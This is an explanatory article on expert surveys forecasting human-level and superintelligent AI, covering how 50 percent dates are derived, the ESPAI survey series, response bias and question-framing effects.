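# Expert Estimates of Superintelligent AI Before 2060: How They Are Made, What They Mean and How They Are Used

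## Superintelligence and the meaning of a 50 percent date

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed AI specialists about when machines might match or surpass people, and have published the answers as probabilities attached to years. Accounts outside the research literature often reduce these answers to the claim that experts give a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2060. In that claim, the experts may be people who build AI systems or people with a record of good forecasts, "superintelligence" may refer to a less capable machine, and the year is a single point from a wide range of dates.

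One estimate of 2060 comes from a 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why. It drew on a survey in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked hundreds of AI experts by what year human-level AI would be 50 percent likely. The median answer was 2040. They also asked how likely superintelligence was within two years of human-level AI (median answer: 10 percent) and within 30 years (75 percent). They did not ask for a calendar date for superintelligence, or how long after human-level AI it would become 50 percent likely. The blog's author guessed 20 years and added them to 2040 to get 2060, while admitting that the figures were speculative.

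The year 2060 also appears in forecasts of other events. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a combined forecast from 2022 that gave a 50 percent chance by 2060 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In their 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, read an expert survey as implying a roughly 50 percent chance by 2060 of a different event, "transformative AI".

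The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey had all published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research rather than AI forecasting, and say they may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that speed AI up or slow it down.

### What the machine must do

Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name: an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. The definition does not specify how the system outperforms humans. Wait But Why distinguishes a machine that thinks as people do, but a million times faster, from one that thinks better. It argues that the quality of thought matters more than speed, because a chimpanzee's brain running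 thousands of times faster would still not reach the human level.

Most published dates are for something less than superintelligence. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. If machines could outdo every plumber at a lower price, plumbing would count even if nobody used them. Full automation of labor (FAOL) covers occupations instead of tasks, and is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents dated the two more than sixty years apart, although they sound like nearly the same event. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume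 that science continues "without major negative disruption", so HLMI dates don't account for events such as a war that halts research.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Other forecasters use the term for a system as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whatever the price.

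Unlike all of these terms, transformative AI is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The LessWrong entry *Transformative AI* contrasts AGI and superintelligence, which describe what a system can do, with transformative AI, which describes what it does to the economy, state power and security. This focus on effects makes the term relevant to policy but hard to define precisely. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, concedes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as a change "comparable to the industrial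 revolution".

| Term | What the system must do | Does physical work count? | Does cost count? | Feasibility or actual use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains | No | No | The system must exist; nobody need use it |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Beat human workers at every task | Yes | Yes, it must be cheaper than workers | Feasibility |
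| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Beat human workers in every occupation | Yes | Yes, it must be cheaper than workers | Feasibility |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Yes, at most five times the cost of human labor | It must be on sale; wide use is not needed |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Bring about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not specified | Not specified | Actual effects on the world |

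These milestones have no fixed order. A machine that out-thinks all of humanity but is extremely expensive to run would meet Bostrom's definition without counting as HLMI. A collection of cheap machines, each slightly better than the worker it could replace, would count as HLMI without being superintelligent. Forecasters' probabilities also depend on which milestone they are asked about. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, in a follow-up to a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments) gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor. They gave a 3.8 percent chance of transformative AI by the same year, defined as world output in one year at least 15 percent above its previous peak.

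The vague boundaries of AGI and superintelligence cause fewer problems while both are far off. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the air above it. Hikers in the valley can plan sensibly for both, but once the haze thickens around them, they cannot say when they entered the cloud. Ord thinks AI has already reached this unclear stage. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing frontier systems already count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar somewhat higher, agrees that this is debatable. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80 percent success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that was close to the level the median expert had expected for the end of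 the year. As of late 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Reading the curve

A 50 percent date is one point on a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that an event has happened by each year. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Her curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. The difference between two points is the chance of arrival between those years, so she gives 40 percent to the two decades after 2030 and 30 percent to the five decades after 2050. Her 50 percent date, 2050, is the median of her distribution, which means she thinks superintelligence is as likely to arrive by then as not.

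Her most likely year could still be earlier than 2050. Her three numbers do not determine the most likely single year (the mode), but suppose it is 2035, with a 3 percent chance. Her cumulative probability by the end of 2035 is only about 24 percent, so she thinks the event probably will not have happened by the end of its most likely year. The mode and the 50 percent date differ because such forecasts are lopsided. Arrival cannot be in the past but can be very far in the future, so the probability is concentrated in the earlier years and followed by a long tail.

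Forethought reports an early-2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27 percent, and the median is 2030. The range from the 10 percent point to the 90 percent point runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before the scenario was published, but the team kept 2027 because it was still the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Several newspapers later compared that most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind, an error that the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tries to correct. Kokotajlo's median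 had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the mismatched comparison made the move look about a year larger.

The mean, or average, year is less stable than the median because very late dates can change it a lot. Our invented forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that superintelligence has not arrived by 2100. If she thinks that in those cases it arrives in 2200, her mean year is about 2080. If she thinks it arrives in 3000, her mean year is about 2240, although her forecast up to 2100 is the same and her median is still 2050. If she thinks it never arrives in those cases, she has no mean year, because they have no date to include in the average. Extreme answers also distort the mean across a group. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the replies of researchers asked in 2023 how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50 percent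 likely. The median reply was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

A forecaster who thinks superintelligence may never arrive can still give an average or median date for the cases in which it does. That median is earlier than the forecaster's 50 percent date, which also takes into account the chance that it never arrives. The invented forecaster gives superintelligence an 80 percent chance of ever arriving, and half of that 80 percent falls before the early 2040s. The same beliefs therefore imply an even chance by the early 2040s if it arrives at all, and an even chance by 2050 overall.

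In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent and a year of 2050. Because that year assumes the event happens, the overall probability by 2050 is 80 percent times 50 percent, or 40 percent. The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional probability is 50 percent at 2050 and 75 percent at 2065, so that point falls around 2057 or 2058. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians taken over separate sets of answers, but a shift of seven or eight years is larger than many of the revisions that make the news.

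Ord objects to single-year forecasts because readers assume a precision the forecaster didn't intend. Forethought suggests that almost everyone who is told "four years" hears something like "between three and five", when the forecaster meant anything from next year to 25 years away. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the forecaster's probability curve instead, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20 percent and 80 percent. This takes a few more words but seems clearly better.

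### Doubt within one head and disagreement between heads

An average estimate of 50 percent for superintelligence by 2060 can come from two kinds of group. In one, every member thinks the chance is 50 percent. In the other, half the members are certain it will arrive by then and half are certain it will not, so half of them will be badly wrong.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how much of each there is among 339 experts. They asked each person for several points on a personal range of outcomes, fitted a distribution to the points, and pooled the distributions. They then split the variance of the pool, a measure of its spread, by a standard identity:

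total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of individual forecasters, and the second is the disagreement among them. Across all the questions for which the two could be separated, uncertainty made up 49 percent of the total and disagreement 51 percent.

For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18 percent. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53 percent of its variance and disagreement between experts for the other 47 percent. Disagreement's share was larger for more distant years, up from 35 percent for 2025. Murphy and colleagues also report cruder figures that don't require fitting a distribution, because fitting means guessing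 at the tails. A quarter of the experts had a central forecast of 9 percent or less, and another quarter were above 30 percent. The typical expert's own middle range was almost as wide as that spread, from 9 to 28 percent.

None of these questions asked for the date of superintelligence, and the even split may not apply to that date. Uncertainty and disagreement also can't serve as proxies for each other. Rich and Tracy, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found that the two showed little tendency to move together. For AI dates, both look large. Forethought compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo and two other researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, for AI able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians are far apart, but each distribution is so wide that the three overlap considerably,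 and a mixture of them is even wider.

Charts of survey results often include a shaded band around the combined curve, which shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view, not how much the experts disagree. In the chart by Grace and colleagues, the band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. They warn that this is because the sample was larger, not because the respondents' predictions had converged. Adamczewski measured the spread of opinion using the individual curves from 2023, with tasks and occupations combined. The median expert gave full automation a 20 percent chance of being feasible by 2048, while the middle half of the experts ranged from 1 percent to 60 percent.

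## What surveys of AI researchers have asked and found

The latest large survey of AI researchers estimates a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2042. It is the fourth round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. Her team collected the answers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

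Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the survey team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues, and that 2,052 of them, or 10 percent, answered. The team had invited some of these respondents by mistake, and removing them left 1,580. AI Impacts is wrong to call this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, because its own list shows 2,778 respondents for the previous round.

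In earlier rounds, the same question had produced dates of 2061 (in 2016), 2059 (in 2022) and 2047 (in 2023). Over eight years, the estimated time until an even chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. But the newest answers are two years old, and the people who gave them had seen none of the models released in 2025 or 2026. All of these dates show what researchers believed when they were asked, and are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

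### Polls before 2012

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence. He asked when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Almost all the answers were split among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 in 2006, 50 years after the workshop there that gave the field its name. The organizers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41 percent) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years", and the remaining 23 expected it within 50 years. Neither this vote nor Michie's produces a 50 percent date, because each person chose one answer without saying how likely they thought it was.

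In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference for researchers trying to build AGI. They asked by what year each of several milestones would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. For a machine that passes the Turing test, meaning that judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's, the median answers were 2020, 2040 and 2075. Twenty-one enthusiasts can't represent the whole field, but later surveys also asked for years at three levels of probability.

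### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, from which Wait But Why took its 2040. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a much lower bar than the HLMI of the later ESPAI surveys, and a machine could meet it whatever it cost to run.

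They approached 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49 percent | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65 percent | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10 percent | 2050 |
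| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29 percent | 2050 |
| All four groups | 549 | 170 | 31 percent | 2040 |

For all respondents together, the median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. The much-quoted 2040 depends heavily on one group. People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but supplied 42 percent of the answers, and they were the only group whose median was that early. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom give the date as "around 2040-2050", which is more cautious than how most people cite it. Wait But Why reached 2060 by adding a guessed 20 years to the overall median of 2040. Adding the same 20 years to the median of the most-cited authors would have given 2070.

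### From 2061 to 2042

In 2016, Grace and her collaborators surveyed published researchers rather than conference audiences. They invited every author who had published the year before at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 352 of 1,634 people responded. The survey used the stricter version of HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the result as an even chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061. This date is later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but the difference doesn't show that experts lost confidence in those three years, because different people were answering a harder question.

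The 2016 answers also differed by region. Researchers from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. A combined date therefore depends on how many people from each region are in the sample. Citation counts and seniority did not predict a person's dates.

In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers again and got an estimate of 2060 for the milestone. They also resurveyed 49 participants from 2016. Their milestone was easier than the 2016 one, requiring machines to outperform the median paid human at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts cites this rewording as a reason not to compare the two surveys directly. It returned to the 2016 wording for its own rerun in the summer of 2022,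 which drew 738 responses.

Portfolio's account of the series gives the result of that rerun as 2059, while AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives it as 2060. The one-year difference is too small to matter for any use of the figure.

For the much larger 2023 round, AI Impacts widened the pool from two venues to six, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and heard from 2,778 people. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Those figures are based on 1,714 answers because the survey software sent each person a random selection of the questions. Others received the question about full automation of labor instead.

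| ESPAI round | Venues | Responses | Response rate | 50 percent date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21 percent | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17 percent | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15 percent | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10 percent | 2042 | 18 |

Most of the shift in the combined date happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The release of ChatGPT in that interval may have contributed, but the pool of respondents also widened, and a new mix of people can shift the combined date even if nobody changes their mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, Grace notes that the wider pool gave answers about existential risk similar to those of the old one. This suggests that widening the pool had little effect on the risk estimates, but it doesn't show whether it affected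 the dates.

At least part of the trend is probably a real change of opinion. Most of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds also received earlier dates in 2023, so the shift was not limited to one strangely worded milestone. The 2024 round drew on the same six venues as the 2023 round, yet the date still came forward by five years, which a wider pool cannot explain.

In a newer but small poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not built for. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it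 in three to five years, so about two thirds placed it no later than 2031. Only 3.9 percent said it was impossible.

That 3.9 percent is far below the 41 percent who voted "never" at Dartmouth twenty years earlier. Both polls had respondents tick a box, and the direction of the change is hard to doubt. Its size is less meaningful because the Dartmouth question covered every aspect of human intelligence, while the Cybernews definition covers much less. The Cybernews poll also cannot extend the ESPAI series, because its definition leaves out physical work and does not mention cost.

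### How often 2060 comes up

In three surveys between 2016 and 2022, machine learning researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061, by 2060, and by 2059 or 2060. Anyone who looked up expert opinion on AI in those years was likely to find one of these dates, which is the most plausible reason the 2060 figure became popular. The dates are not forecasts of superintelligence, which the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) covers only by asking how soon it might follow human-level AI.

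The near agreement of the three surveys is weaker confirmation than it appears, because all three drew on authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 49 people took part in both 2016 and 2019. Repeating the survey would not reveal a blind spot shared by this community. The agreement is also partly a coincidence of differing definitions. Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier milestone, which consistent forecasters should have expected sooner, yet the date barely differed. Either researchers had become slightly more cautious by 2019, or respondents did not pay close attention to the exact definition.

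One point in favor of these answers is that the forecast date stayed at roughly 2061 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The expected wait therefore shrank by about one year per year, as it should when people have a date in mind and learn nothing that changes it. If researchers had simply repeated "45 years" at every survey, as in the old joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away, the date would have moved to 2067 by 2022.

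Since 2023, results from the series have not supported 2060, even as a date for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions the 2022 survey's estimate of 2060 only as the starting point of a 13-year shift. The organizers have replaced the 2022 survey twice, so writers who still cite 2060 as the date experts give are relying on outdated results.

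### Who answers, and who does not

Fifteen percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. This low rate skews the results only if people with certain views were more likely to respond, and the size of the error would then be unknown. Survey researchers call this non-response bias.

Surveys miss the latest dates when people skeptical of AI don't take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He told them that it was biased and a waste of time, and let them print his refusal. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the problem more generally about Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), arguing that many researchers aren't concerned about AI risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently.

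Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say its interest in speculative futures draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

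Grace's team had tried to prevent such problems when recruiting. For the 2023 round, they listed everyone who had published at the six venues in the previous year and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. They put the 20,066 addresses in random order, offered payment to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003, and compared response rates. They then offered everyone $50. They announced the survey in advance and sent repeated reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would have little reason to treat it differently from any other survey.

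Grace answers the critics in the FAQ. She says people did not drop out when they reached the alarming questions. Of those who answered any question, 95 percent finished the survey, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. In 2022 she also tried several combinations of institutions and logos on the invitation and found no systematic difference in who replied, though she adds that this was not a careful experiment.

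Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. This is a good answer to the claim that the result came from worried people choosing to take part, but it does not apply to the HLMI date. People may also take part because they find AI progress exciting, and they may expect HLMI sooner. The FAQ contains no similar comparison for dates.

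The evidence on whether non-response skewed the dates comes from differences between groups. In 2023 women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average invited person. But they made up only about a tenth of those invited, so even if their average probability of HLMI by 2047 were 20 points below the men's, weighting them correctly would move the overall average by less than one point. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84 percent of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall estimate earlier. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the average rate, which probably matters little if seniority was as unrelated to dates as it had been in 2016.

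These corrections are small because they cover only traits that the team could look up for people who did not respond, and opinions are not among them. Suppose the 85 percent who did not respond would have given HLMI by 2047 an average probability of 40 percent instead of 50. The average for everyone invited would then be 41.5 percent. The combined curve rises by about two points a year between 2027 and 2047, so a shortfall of 8.5 points would push the 50 percent date back by at least four years. A difference of the same size in the other direction would bring the date forward by a similar amount, and the published data do not rule out either case.

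Grace defends the response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 percent, but rates fall as invitation lists grow, and about 10 percent would be normal for a list of more than 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50 percent more respondents than ESPAI 2023, had a response rate of 4 percent. AI Impacts also criticizes that survey for apparently excluding 20 percent of the completed questionnaires. That criticism is weaker now that Grace's own team has removed 23 percent of the responses to the 2024 round, though the team states its reason.

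The O'Donovan survey asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, while ESPAI asked for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers in the O'Donovan survey named existential risk. Some people cite this survey as proof that ESPAI misrepresents the field, but a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation.

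Even if every invited person replied, a survey of AI researchers may lean toward optimism about what the field can achieve, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. This bias would make the forecast dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists it among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

The other gap in the sample probably makes the forecasts too late. ESPAI finds its respondents through their publications at six venues, where the companies that build the most advanced models have been publishing less and less. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from those companies. It is uncertain how they would have answered, but the heads of the leading laboratories expect much faster progress than the median outside expert. Interviews are a poor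 substitute for surveying these researchers. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are heavily overrepresented.

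Grace concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, but suggests that the team could measure some of it by offering a random group of people much more than $50 to respond. The extra money would bring in some people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation. If their forecast dates matched everyone else's, reluctance to answer would have little to do with opinion. This experiment would be more useful with each round, because the response rate has fallen from 21 percent to 10 percent.

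## How the wording of the question moves the answer

The 2023 ESPAI survey produced different dates depending on how it worded the question, and would have done so even if everyone invited had replied. Grace's team gave random groups of respondents different versions of what looks like nearly the same question. Respondents who saw one version gave an even chance that machines that outdo people at all work would be feasible by about 2040. For those who saw another version, the date was 2116. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording of a question changes the answers but the subject stays the same. Because the versions were assigned at random, the groups should have held much the same beliefs, so a gap this large has to come from the questions.

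### Naming a year or naming a probability

A pollster can ask for a point on someone's cumulative curve in two ways. A fixed-years question names a year and asks for a probability, and a fixed-probabilities question names a probability and asks for a year. ESPAI uses one form throughout for half of its respondents and the other form for the rest. A respondent with a settled view would give answers on the same curve either way.

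As a group, the researchers did not. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023 before any curve-fitting.

| Form of question | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10 percent in 5 years, 50 percent in 20, 90 percent in 50 | 10 percent in 40 years, 50 percent in 70, 90 percent in 100 |
| Fixed years | 10 percent within 10 years, 30 percent within 20, 50 percent within 40 | 0 percent within 10 years, 2 percent within 20, 10 percent within 50 |

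Respondents put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away when the question fixed the probabilities, and 40 years away when it fixed the years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 17 and 34 years, still a twofold difference. Counted from 2023, those are 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling both sets of answers.

Expert opinion moved away from 2060 less decisively in the 2023 survey than the headline suggests. If Grace's team had used only the fixed-years form, it would have reported 2057. Some of the shift since 2022 would still have appeared, because even the later-leaning half of the 2023 sample gave a shorter forecast than the combined 37 years in 2022.

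The effect has the same direction in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, and it also appears for much less ambitious milestones. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50 percent chance that machines could fully take over the work of a retail salesperson by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85 percent of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date when that chance would reach 50 percent.

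The reason for this is uncertain, but an obvious weakness of the fixed-probabilities form is that asking when HLMI will be 90 percent likely assumes that it eventually will be. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive still has to give a number of years, and may choose one that feels long, such as 50. In the fixed-years form, the same person can answer "20 percent".

Experiments on judgment also give some reason to prefer fixed years. People who judge how likely a given range is tend to be less overconfident than people who must produce a range themselves. The HLMI answers fit this pattern: the fixed-probabilities medians climb from 10 to 90 percent in 45 years, while the fixed-years medians reach only 50 percent after 40. If that is the right explanation, the fixed-years answer of 2057 deserves more weight than the fixed-probabilities answer of 2040. The same choice arises whenever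 forecasters estimate a quantity. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) explains that tournaments have commonly divided the range of outcomes into bins and asked for the probability of each, although organizers could ask directly for quantiles, the values that correspond to given probabilities.

### Tasks and occupations

Replacing "every task" with "all occupations" makes the estimated date much later. In 2023, the group asked about HLMI gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 people asked about FAOL gave a 50% chance by 2116, although both definitions treat cost and feasibility the same way.

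The order of the dates is puzzling. An occupation is either a large, complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon or any other worker does. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, or nearly so, and the probability of FAOL by a given year should be at least about as high as that of HLMI. The survey found it far lower. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent with each other.

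Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. They point to two differences in the questionnaire besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI group was told to rule out major disruptions, so the FAOL group may have been allowing for wars and collapses.

A rough calculation makes this hard to believe. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the combined curves, FAOL reaches only 20 percent by 2051, when HLMI has just passed 50 percent. Suppose that the two are really the same event, and let *q* be the chance that no major disruption happens by 2051. The chance of FAOL by then must be at least *q* times the HLMI figure:

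0.20 ≥ *q* × 0.50, so *q* ≤ 0.40

For the missing sentence to explain the FAOL group's answers, the researchers would have to see at least a 60 percent chance of a major disruption within 28 years. They would also have to think of this unprompted, because they never saw the sentence.

The other difference is in the questions that came first. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be fully automatable, then did the same for an existing occupation they thought would be among the last. All occupations can't be automatable until the slowest one is, so respondents had in effect already set a minimum for their FAOL answer. The HLMI group did not have to name the hardest task it could think of. This difference would at least push the FAOL dates later, which is the direction of the observed gap. It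 doesn't make the FAOL answers worse, because answering a question about "every task" may require thinking of a hard case, even if the question doesn't prompt respondents to do so.

Respondents may also have pictured different things depending on the wording. "Task" suggests something short and well specified, such as translating a page or folding a shirt. "Occupation" brings to mind responsibility, difficult customers, physical dexterity and other demands that the job description leaves out. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, even if the instructions ask only about feasibility. A researcher who started thinking about what employers would let machines do, instead of what machines could do, could easily add decades to their estimate.

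These explanations can all be partly true, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. Grace's team could easily learn more by dropping the four occupations for a random half of the FAOL group, or by asking the same people both questions and seeing whether the gap remains once they notice it. The arithmetic already makes the disruption clause a much weaker explanation than the other two.

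The FAOL date is also less reliable than the HLMI date. It moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then down to 2116 in 2023, while the HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. The FAOL date is partly extrapolated as well, because the fixed-years form stops at 50 years, where the median answer was still only 10 percent, and the probabilities beyond that point come from the fitted curve.

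A third question gives a date close to the HLMI one. The survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, without accelerating, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

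Most writers who cite the survey don't mention this gap. Adamczewski found that the HLMI result has been reported far more widely than the FAOL result, although the survey gives them equal prominence. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the gap but defines HLMI as Müller and Bostrom's much easier milestone, which would make a later date for full automation unsurprising.

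### Forecasting what a panel will say

Some questions ask experts to predict other people's opinions, and the answers are easy to misreport. In the first survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Under "rapid progress", AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. "Moderate progress" lies in between.

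The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, writing that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election model may predict that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote and has a 90 percent chance of winning. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, raised this objection in November 2025 and illustrated it with a volcano. If respondents are asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again, the only sensible answers are close to 0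 or close to 100, and neither shows how likely the respondent thinks an eruption is.

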